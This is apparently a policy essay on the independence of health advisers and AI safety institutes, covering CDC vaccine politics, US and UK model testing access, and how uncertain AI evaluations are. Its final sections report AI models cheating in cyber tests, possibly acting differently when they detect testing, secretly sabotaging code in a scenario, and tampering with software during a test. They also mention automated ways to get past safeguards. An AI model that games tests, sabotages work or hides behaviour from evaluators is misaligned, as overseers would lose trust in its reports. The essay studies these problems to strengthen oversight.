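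Delays in CDC action were harder to see than changes to the agency's text. By July 2020, CDC experts had decided that the evidence supported requiring masks on public transport, and they began drafting an order, according to KFF Health News' *Trump White House Interfered With CDC Covid Reports, House Panel Finds*. The CDC did not issue an order until late January 2021, after Trump had left office.

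### The vaccine committee since 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist before he became health secretary, went further than the first Trump administration by changing who gave the advice. In May 2025, without consulting the CDC's vaccine committee, ACIP, he announced that the agency would stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On 9 June he removed all 17 committee members. He chose eight replacements within days and later added others.

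The new committee soon began to narrow the advice. In September 2025 it voted against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and it postponed a vote on the hepatitis B vaccine (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). In December it voted to end the recommendation that every baby receive a hepatitis B dose at birth.

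By then the CDC had also lost its director. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez in July 2025, and the administration dismissed her in August, less than a month later. Several senior CDC scientists resigned in protest. Monarez told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve ACIP's recommendations in advance and dismiss career scientists. Kennedy denied this, but officials themselves said she was dismissed because she wasn't aligned with the president's agenda, according to Associated Press' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026).

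On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. It now recommended the vaccines for flu, rotavirus, hepatitis A and B, Covid-19 and the respiratory virus RSV only for children at high risk, though parents of other children could still choose them after talking to a doctor. The CDC did this without consulting ACIP, its vaccine advisory committee, even though Kennedy had picked the committee's members (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*).

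The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March, District Judge Brian Murphy blocked the new schedule, set aside the votes ACIP had taken under Kennedy and barred 13 Kennedy appointees from serving. The law requires federal advisory committees to be balanced, but Murphy found that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the administration appealed only the part of the ruling about the appointees.

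Trump tried again on 10 August with an executive order that called for fewer childhood vaccines and separate measles, mumps and rubella injections, and urged states to reconsider their school vaccine requirements. Dorit Reiss, a specialist in vaccine law, told Mosbergen that an executive order can't change the schedule, and that the CDC would probably face the same legal challenge if it acted on the order. Erica Schwartz, whom the Senate had confirmed as CDC director five days earlier by 51 votes to 44, hadn't promised to stand up to Trump or Kennedy if she disagreed with them.

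The lawsuit protected the old recommendations but left the country without a working committee. ACIP didn't meet between Murphy's ruling and early October. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) describes how decisions had stopped. For example, the Food and Drug Administration had recently approved a new flu vaccine that did well in tests on older adults, but the CDC is responsible for telling doctors how to use it.

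At the appeal hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer argued that Kennedy couldn't safely appoint anyone new while the order stood. Some judges also had doubts about the order, and Chief Judge David Barron said it didn't explain what authorised or justified blocking the appointees. The case was still unsettled on 10 November, when IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quoted advice to "rely on other sources to verify" what the CDC publishes.

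### Were Kennedy's reasons good ones?

Kennedy said a "clean sweep" was needed to restore public confidence in vaccine science. He accused ACIP of persistent conflicts of interest and of acting as a rubber stamp for new vaccines, though he accepted that most members probably meant well.

Conflicts of interest had been a problem, but mostly much earlier. Kennedy pointed to a 1997 vote on a rotavirus vaccine, in which four of the eight voting members had financial ties to companies working on rival versions. He also cited a 2009 inspector general's report, which found at least one omission in 97% of the disclosure forms from the CDC's outside advisers. But an incomplete form doesn't prove a conflict, and the report covered all the CDC's advisory committees in 2007, not just ACIP. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring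 a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. When so few members have a conflict, the obvious remedy is for those members to sit out the relevant votes.

The rubber-stamp charge is harder to test. ACIP recommended most of the vaccines it considered, but that isn't surprising, because the Food and Drug Administration normally approves a vaccine as safe and effective first. ACIP has also reversed itself, withdrawing its recommendation for that rotavirus vaccine in 1999 after reports of bowel obstruction in infants, and advising against a nasal flu vaccine in 2016 that had stopped working well.

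His claim about public confidence had some basis, because many Republicans had stopped trusting the CDC, but overall trust fell further after his changes.

The health department also justified the removals on the grounds that all 17 members had joined under President Biden and that Trump couldn't otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. Voters might reasonably object if one president's appointees held a majority on an advisory committee for most of the next president's term, but staggered terms exist to slow such changes down. A gentler solution would have been to fill the seats as they came free and let the CDC director reject advice publicly, with reasons.

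### Rival advice

Other bodies took over part of ACIP's job. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own schedule, which recommends Covid-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, whereas the CDC leaves the decision to families and their doctors. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations, and a group of north-eastern states did something similar. States have also challenged the cut in childhood recommendations in court, and Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a federal judge in California let a coalition of them proceed.

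Insurance coverage generally follows ACIP's recommendations, so money mattered as much as expertise. In September 2025, the main insurers' association promised that its members would keep covering every vaccine ACIP had recommended before that month. This kept vaccines free for many families, but the promise was voluntary and ran only until the end of 2026.

The drawback of rival advice is that the parents of a healthy one-year-old may now hear different things from the CDC, their state and their paediatrician, and many have no good way to choose. Paul Offit, a vaccine expert in Philadelphia, expected the August executive order to create "confusion and chaos" even though he thought it would change nothing legally. Even if the conflicting advice confuses them, parents are better off with one reliable source than with none.

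### Which protections held?

| Protection | What happened | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on directing individual cases | Swedish ministers had no wish to overrule the agency in early 2020 | Untested |
| Fixed terms | Kennedy removed all 17 ACIP members before their terms ended | No |
| Senate confirmation | The administration dismissed Monarez within a month of it | No |
| Control of publication | The White House controlled the CDC's media contacts in 2020, and appointees interfered with guidance | No |
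| Budget and staff | The CDC lost more than 3,000 employees after January 2025, over a quarter of its workforce | No |
| Appointment rules | A judge blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees after nine months | Partly; under appeal |
| Duty to consult | A judge blocked the January 2026 schedule because the CDC hadn't involved ACIP | Yes, so far |
| Outside bodies | Medical societies and states issued their own advice | Yes, with conflicting advice |

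Rules about procedure held up better than rules about membership. A judge can easily check whether the CDC consulted a committee before it changed the schedule, but making a health secretary keep unwanted advisers is much harder. Murphy's order didn't bring back the 17 original members.

The duty to consult ACIP is also weaker than it looks, because its effect depends on who sits on the committee. If the appeal court lets Kennedy choose the members freely, he could put the same cuts to a friendly ACIP and still follow the correct procedure. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports similar worries about the committee's new charter. A stronger rule would let bodies outside the health department, such as scientific academies or the states, appoint some of the members, so that no single official could replace everyone.

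Courts are also slow. The January schedule was in effect for ten weeks before Murphy blocked it. That delay is bearable for routine childhood vaccines but would be very long in the first wave of an epidemic.

Sweden's commission wanted to protect against the Public Health Agency's own mistakes rather than political pressure. It recommended that the government no longer rely on the agency alone for advice in a pandemic, and that the agency hear from a wider range of scientists, including its critics. Outside bodies can challenge an agency that is honestly mistaken and replace one that politicians have captured.

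Outside experts could replace the CDC's vaccine advice because most of the evidence is public, and a paediatricians' society can read the same trials as the CDC. An AI safety institute would be harder to replace, because outsiders would need access to the same unreleased models and, for some tests, the same secrets.

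## Who controls what AI institutes can test and publish?

Neither AISI nor CAISSI has the final say over what it tests and publishes. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISSI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and Anthropic seems to have complied.

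Laws could fix part of this. A duty to publish would protect an institute from its own politicians, and a duty to share models would stop companies from refusing access. But British law cannot make an American company defy an order from Washington, and most of the models AISI cares about are American.

### The American institute

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly out of dislike of Anthropic. That is plausible because the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier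 in the year for refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks" (*Scoop*, 2026). Sixteen weeks later, CAISI still had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

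The halt to publication followed Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order doesn't mention CAISSI. It requires the Treasury and the security agencies to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and lets the National Security Agency's director decide which models are powerful enough to need special handling. Developers and researchers may see the assessments "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for informing the public.

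A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the reason was growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or make biological weapons. That concern justifies withholding some details, but it is a weak reason to withhold every report.

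Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that its reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the changes of director and the block on reports. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study them and publish "as appropriate".

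CAISI didn't stop publishing entirely. In July it and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. One report doesn't prove a policy of publishing only about foreign models. But an institute that reports the faults of Chinese models but not American ones will look like a party to a trade dispute, even if everything it publishes is correct.

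CAISSI didn't have much influence inside government either. In June the administration placed an export control order on Anthropic, and the company withdrew its newest models, Mythos and Fable, as Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. CAISSI seems to have tested the technology only days before. Transformer concluded that CAISSI's results made little difference, and that the outcome depended on which officials and business leaders the president listened to.

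By October, when the institute had its current name, the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the institute. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISSI when he told it to stop publishing.

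The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who declined to be named. Their account, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is less specific than the October account, but the two agree on where control was moving.

Critics fear that the White House will alter or bury findings to please the AI industry. Others think that moving closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and money. Both could happen. CAISSI's tests hardly affected the decision on Mythos, so it could benefit from being closer to the people who make such decisions. Nobody has documented a case of the White House changing a result, but outsiders can't check for interference if they never see the results, and the CDC's experience in 2020 is a reason not to rely on goodwill.

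CAISI needs the money, since Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. By that count, AISI has almost six times as much funding. It also has more than three times the staff.

### The British institute

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, reportedly without letting AISI test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. In April, Anthropic had let AISI test a preview of the original Mythos.

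On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. The request came from Cairncross's office. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, and that it considered itself entitled to review them first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so either American agencies had already reviewed Astra or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

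The request resembled the June order, which invited companies to give the US government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners". Even a short delay can cut into AISI's testing time. If a company finishes a model 40 days before launch and American agencies use the first 30, AISI has ten days left to test it. AISI has spent longer than that just improving the software around one model to see its full capabilities.

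Anthropic appears to have agreed to the request. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. OpenAI declined to comment, and no report has established what it did.

Besides Mythos 5.1, the request reportedly covered the models that the two companies launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI could have used the public versions like any other customer, but their safeguards would have hidden much of what the models can do. AISI didn't have even customer access to Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards and so probably most needed testing.

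The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer stance on international AI safety work. The Telegraph report came 17 days after Politico's, but the interruption may have lasted longer, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement 40 days before the reversal became public. By 1 December AISI had published results from testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which would be hard to do without OpenAI's help.

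The American reasons for delaying AISI's tests were understandable. If a model can find flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use, any government would want to fix its own systems before many people had the model. But AISI is part of an allied government, not a commercial customer, and it's good at finding the flaws. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISSI. The delay therefore left Americans less safe too. With CAISSI's reports on hold, the delay also cut off the government tester most likely to tell the public anything about new American models.

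### Permission, access and foreign governments

CAISSI depends on politicians for permission to publish, as some pandemic advisers did. Government policy kept SAGE's early papers secret for months, and the White House controlled the CDC's contact with the media. AISI has more freedom to publish, but that freedom is not much more secure. British ministers have so far been happy to let it publish, but no law obliges them to continue.

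The pandemic offers less precedent for AI institutes' dependence on companies for access. Pandemic advisers also lacked data, but mostly because nobody had collected them. SAGE underestimated the epidemic in early March 2020 mainly because there were too few tests.

China withheld information at the start, but outsiders could partly work around this. On 17 January 2020, Imperial College modellers estimated the size of the Wuhan outbreak from three infected travellers found abroad. Wuhan's airport served roughly 19 million people, and about 3,300 passengers a day flew abroad from it. Over the ten days or so between infection and detection, someone in the area had about a 1 in 576 chance of flying abroad (10 × 3,300 ÷ 19 million). Three cases abroad implied about 1,700 cases in and around Wuhan (3 × 576), when China had reported 41.

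Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI model that is still inside a company. A virus spreads to countries that can then study it themselves, but outsiders can measure little about an unreleased model. Models that anyone can download are more like the virus, and AISI and CAISI didn't need White House approval to obtain one. Western governments may therefore find it easier to examine a leading Chinese model than an American one.

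Roche's control over its trial data for Tamiflu, a flu drug it made and governments stockpiled for a pandemic, is a better comparison with an AI company's control over its own product. In 2009 researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for the full reports of its trials. Roche didn't hand them all over until 2013, by which time Britain had spent £424 million on the drug. The full reports showed that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and gave no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Drug regulators were still in a stronger position than AISI, because a company can't sell a medicine until it has given them enough evidence to license it.

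Dependence on a foreign government can affect what a body publishes as well as what it can study. In January 2020 the WHO publicly praised China's openness while its officials complained in private that China wasn't sharing enough data, as the Associated Press later reported from recordings of internal meetings. The WHO had no power to enter Wuhan without China's permission, and it may have needed to flatter China to get any information at all. But the praise gave the rest of the world a false picture of how much China was sharing.

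AISI could face the same temptation the next time a finding would embarrass the White House or an American developer. There's no sign that the US has asked it to suppress a finding, or that it has done so unprompted. But readers now know that the US can interrupt its access, and whenever AISI publishes a mild report, some will wonder whether that influenced it.

The US government may also attach unrelated conditions to access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the lawyer Preston Byrne suggesting that Britain might get American software earlier if it weren't "the global leader in censorship". Byrne was speaking for himself, but an administration that disliked British rules on online speech could make earlier access depend on changing them.

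### A legal duty to share models

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Britain could, for example, require any company selling a sufficiently powerful model there to give AISI a version to test a set number of days before launch.

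This would stop a company from refusing because it expected a bad result or disliked the terms. It would also have helped in September. The White House made a request, not an order, so a company with a legal duty to AISI would have had a good excuse to decline.

The duty would help much less if the US government ordered a company not to share a model. Bloomberg reported that the US had earlier barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company can't obey a ban like that and also give the model to British testers, so it would probably obey the US and launch late in Britain, or not at all. British hospitals and businesses would then lose access to the model, including for finding flaws in their own systems. A treaty guaranteeing each country's institute access to the other's models would address the problem more directly, but the US would have to be willing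 to sign one.

The main argument against compulsion is that companies cooperate more closely when access is voluntary. A helpful company can provide unfinished models, versions without safeguards, and engineers who explain strange results. It's hard to write a law that requires all of this, and a company that feels threatened may hand over only the minimum. AISI's record gives the argument some support, since companies have let it find vulnerabilities in their models and then published that it had found them.

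But nobody has tested whether compulsion would end that cooperation. Banks must give supervisors their records, and they still talk to them informally and regularly. Voluntary access also gives companies leverage over AISI, which has to stay on good terms with them. The best compromise is probably to keep testing voluntary by default, with a law that compels access only when a company refuses. Companies would then have a reason to agree terms early, and AISI would rarely need to use its powers.

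It has become doubtful whether the American system is voluntary. The June order ruled out compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, but later that month the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind. By August the companies reportedly needed government approval for their lists of early users, though the White House still described participation as voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators asked that month what the policy was.

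The public can't easily find out who controls AI testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite a September agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them. An informal system lets officials pressure companies without a rule that anyone can read or challenge, whereas a statute would at least define who may demand what.

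### The EU's powers

The European Union already has compulsory powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access through its software interface or to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

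These powers would have covered only some of the models in the September dispute. The AI Office could have demanded access to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol once they were on sale in Europe, but probably not to Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, when AISI does its most useful work. The AI Office is therefore better placed to deal with a dangerous product already on sale than to warn ministers about one before its release.

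The AI Office isn't independent of politicians either. It belongs to the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the US and may not want a dispute over one model. Engineers will also tell a tester less about problems they only half understand if the tester can fine their company. Britain could reduce this risk by giving enforcement to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to do the testing.

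### An independent clearing house

A clearing house for evaluations would collect results from developers and government testers and share them with every participating country. Developers would go through one agreed set of tests instead of ten, and no single minister could suppress a finding that other governments already had. The clearing house in Trump's June order, which the Treasury leads, has the different job of coordinating work to find and fix software flaws.

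Virologists already have something similar in GISAID, a database where laboratories share the genetic sequences of viruses. It helped them track new variants of Covid-19 within days. But GISAID depends on what its contributors choose to submit. In early 2023 Chinese scientists uploaded genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to many of the first cases. The data then became unavailable, but scientists abroad had already downloaded them.

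An AI clearing house would probably have the same strength and weakness. It would protect results that had already been shared, but it couldn't obtain a model that a company or the White House wanted to withhold. It would have softened the effect of the June order, since other countries would already have had CAISSI's earlier findings, but it would have done little about the September request. It would also hold several companies' secrets in one place, making it an obvious target for spies. American law would govern it if it were based in the US, and people would doubt its independence if the companies funded it.

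The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by two members of the House of Representatives, would instead spread testing among private bodies. CAISSI would license independent organisations to audit models, and leading developers would have to hire one. Several auditors would be harder to silence than one government office. But each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do with accountants, and the bill wouldn't require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations.

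### A separate legal footing

CAISSI's duties aren't set out in law, so an administration can change or ignore them. AISI is similarly exposed, and the prime minister moved it to a new department in July without needing a vote in Parliament. Another bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISSI's existing role into law and order a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST, perhaps as a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War instead, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome bad news about a major industry.

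Legal status would make CAISSI harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It wouldn't by itself have prevented the June order to stop publishing, because an agency protected by law can still be told what it may release. Moving CAISSI to the Department of War could make publication less likely. In American public health, courts could most easily enforce rules about procedure, so a law for CAISSI or AISI should include a specific duty that a judge could enforce, such as a deadline for publishing the results of each test.

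AISI can warn the prime minister quickly because it works in the Cabinet Office, and ministers might stop consulting it if it became an independent agency. A detailed statute would soon be out of date, since the tests change every few months. That is a reason to require the institute by law to publish but let it choose its tests.

Funding may be the most immediate constraint in the US. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISSI, but congressional budget rules limited the other bill to $20 million, about a quarter of what AISI already has.

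## How does the uncertainty in AI evaluations differ from that in epidemiology?

In early 2020, epidemiologists were counting real deaths without knowing how many people had caught the virus. AI testers, by contrast, know exactly how many times a model tried a task, but the task only imitates what ministers fear, such as an attack on a hospital's network. Most of the uncertainty in an AI evaluation is therefore about how the test relates to the real world, and the statistical range around a score does not include this uncertainty.

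AI testers also get less feedback from real-world events. Covid-19 forecasters found out within weeks when they were wrong, but a model that could help cause a rare catastrophe may look harmless for years.

### What can fifty failures establish?

One genuine success shows that a model can do something, at least under the test conditions, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 50 times and always fails. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. The testers can be fairly confident that the model succeeds less than one time in 17, but they can't rule out occasional success.

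| True success rate | Chance that 50 test attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 18% |
| 1% | 61% | 87% |
| 5.8% | 5% | over 99.9% |

If the true rate is 1%, the test will miss it about 60% of the time, yet someone with 200 attempts will probably succeed at least once. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, a long run at a hacking task cost about $10 on average, so 200 attempts would cost around $2,000. To rule out a 1% success rate with the same confidence, testers would need 299 failures in a row. AISI could afford that for its most worrying tasks, but less easily for every task and every new model.

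Drug companies have the same problem with rare side effects, and approximate the upper bound as 3/*n*, which gives 6% for 50 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces this rule in the medical literature back to 1975. When a trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. A minister could ask an AI safety institute similar questions.

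These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose the 50 attempts were ten prompts tried five times each, and that each prompt either always works or never does. The testers would then have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would rise to 26%. The 87% figure would be too low for an attacker who learns from each failure. It could also be too high, since an attacker whose model lacks a crucial piece of knowledge may fail all 200 times.

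*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) drops the assumption that every prompt is equally dangerous. It estimates each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, even if the prompt hasn't yet produced one. If those chances are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…. The paper then fits a trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extends it to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

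In one study that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but such a forecast gives a developer more information than a report that testing found no misuse. The method works only if the test prompts resemble the ones people will use, and the study's simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers.

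Small samples also make successes hard to interpret. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model became the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10, but on these numbers alone the difference could be due to chance.

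A model's score also depends on how many attempts testers count. The main statistic AISI reports from pre-deployment tests is the pass rate, which its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks a model solves at least once in a set number of attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt would score about 20% with one attempt per task and 67% with five.

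### Weak elicitation

The 5.8% is an upper bound on how often the model succeeds in one set-up. Better prompts, better tools or more computing time might raise the success rate, so the same result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Computing time makes a surprisingly large difference to a model's test results. Testers usually limit it by capping the number of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task let the best models reliably complete cyber tasks that would take a human expert roughly 14 hours, up from roughly 2.

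No model AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who ran a model on it 1,000 times, with 10 million tokens per attempt, would have seen only failures and calculated an upper bound of 0.3% on the model's success rate. The bound would have been correct for that budget but badly misleading as a measure of the model's ability.

It's hard to know when to stop raising the token budget. In AISI's March research, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. The benefit also varies by task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that going beyond the usual budgets helped much less with health questions and two sets of software tasks than with difficult mathematics and hacking.

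Epidemiologists also miss cases when they test too little, but the resulting errors can go in either direction. Uncounted mild cases made swine flu look deadlier than it was, and uncounted infections made Covid-19 look rarer. Weak elicitation mostly makes a model look safer than it is. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers should publish their results as lower bounds on capability and disclose how hard they tried to elicit it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and calls a capability claim without those details "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

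A score can also be too high, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in the test environment hasn't shown that it can break into a system, so evaluators need to check how a model succeeded before treating its score as even a lower bound on its capability.

### Tests that don't resemble real use

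The simulated network in "The Last Ones" has no defenders watching it and lacks common security tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

An unrealistic test can also hide an ability. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is meant to test attacks on industrial control equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI pointed this out but didn't say how many attempts the model had made, so readers couldn't calculate an upper bound on its success rate.

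Testers also tend to study a model on its own, whereas people use it inside an application that adds tools and instructions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing the whole application. That would be more realistic, but one model may be used in thousands of applications, and an institute that tests before release can't know what most of them will be.

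### Models that may recognise a test

Some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and may behave differently when tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently inside their networks, but this doesn't show that the difference affects their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not their output stated that they were in a test. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

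This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a scenario that gave models a reason to secretly sabotage code. An older model, Opus 4.1, did so 0.8% of the time, and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic warned that the scenario was contrived and that the results might depend on whether the models suspected they were being tested. Opus 4.1's sabotage was also so rare that a tester who ran the scenario only 50 times would have missed it about two times in three.

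Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 a random sample of 9,000 past requests from its own staff and found no sabotage. If its checks would have caught every case, the true rate of sabotage on such requests is probably below 1 in 3,000. Real requests are much better evidence than an invented scenario, though few of them may have given the model any reason to misbehave.

Epidemiologists have to allow for people changing their behaviour during an epidemic, but not for the virus reacting to being studied. AI evaluations have this additional source of uncertainty because a model may behave differently when it is being tested, and nobody yet knows how large the resulting error is.

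### Safeguards and models that change

AISI's finding that Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower" was out of date within weeks. By May, AISI reported, a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The model's name hadn't changed, so a minister who remembered only the earlier result would have been wrong about the newer version.

Safeguards can weaken after a test even if the developer doesn't change them. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for generating phrasings that get past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. A safeguard that had held against every known attack in January might have failed against this one. In October, AISI assessed open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. Their developers had tried to make them safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. This worked, but users might be able to undo the protection by training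 the models further.

Viruses change too, but a more dangerous variant usually shows up in hospital figures even if nobody has retested the virus, while a change to a model may go unnoticed until someone tests it again.

### When will events correct the testers?

Epidemiologists can eventually correct their models using data on cases and deaths. Better figures helped change SAGE's advice between 13 and 16 March 2020, and hospital data showed within weeks that Omicron was milder than the modellers had assumed. AI evaluators may get similar feedback on common harms such as fraud, where there are many victims and someone records the losses.

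Waiting does little to settle a disagreement about a rare catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the first expert is right and 99% if the second is. Ten such years would therefore only slightly favour the second expert's estimate, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten. If the catastrophe did happen, the correction would come too late to be useful.

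Smaller incidents do provide some feedback. After AI agents attacked real targets during one of AISI's own tests in July 2026, AISI studied why the model involved, Mythos 5, had tampered with software that other people might install. This led to a test that AISI could run on other models, and in September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed similar behavior in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

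Incidents give AI testers some real-world evidence, but they are an incomplete substitute for a death count. Somebody has to notice and report each one, and nobody knows how many minor incidents to expect for each disaster. Incidents also reveal more about some dangers than others, because an agent that misbehaves on the internet leaves traces, while someone who gets useful advice about a pathogen may not.

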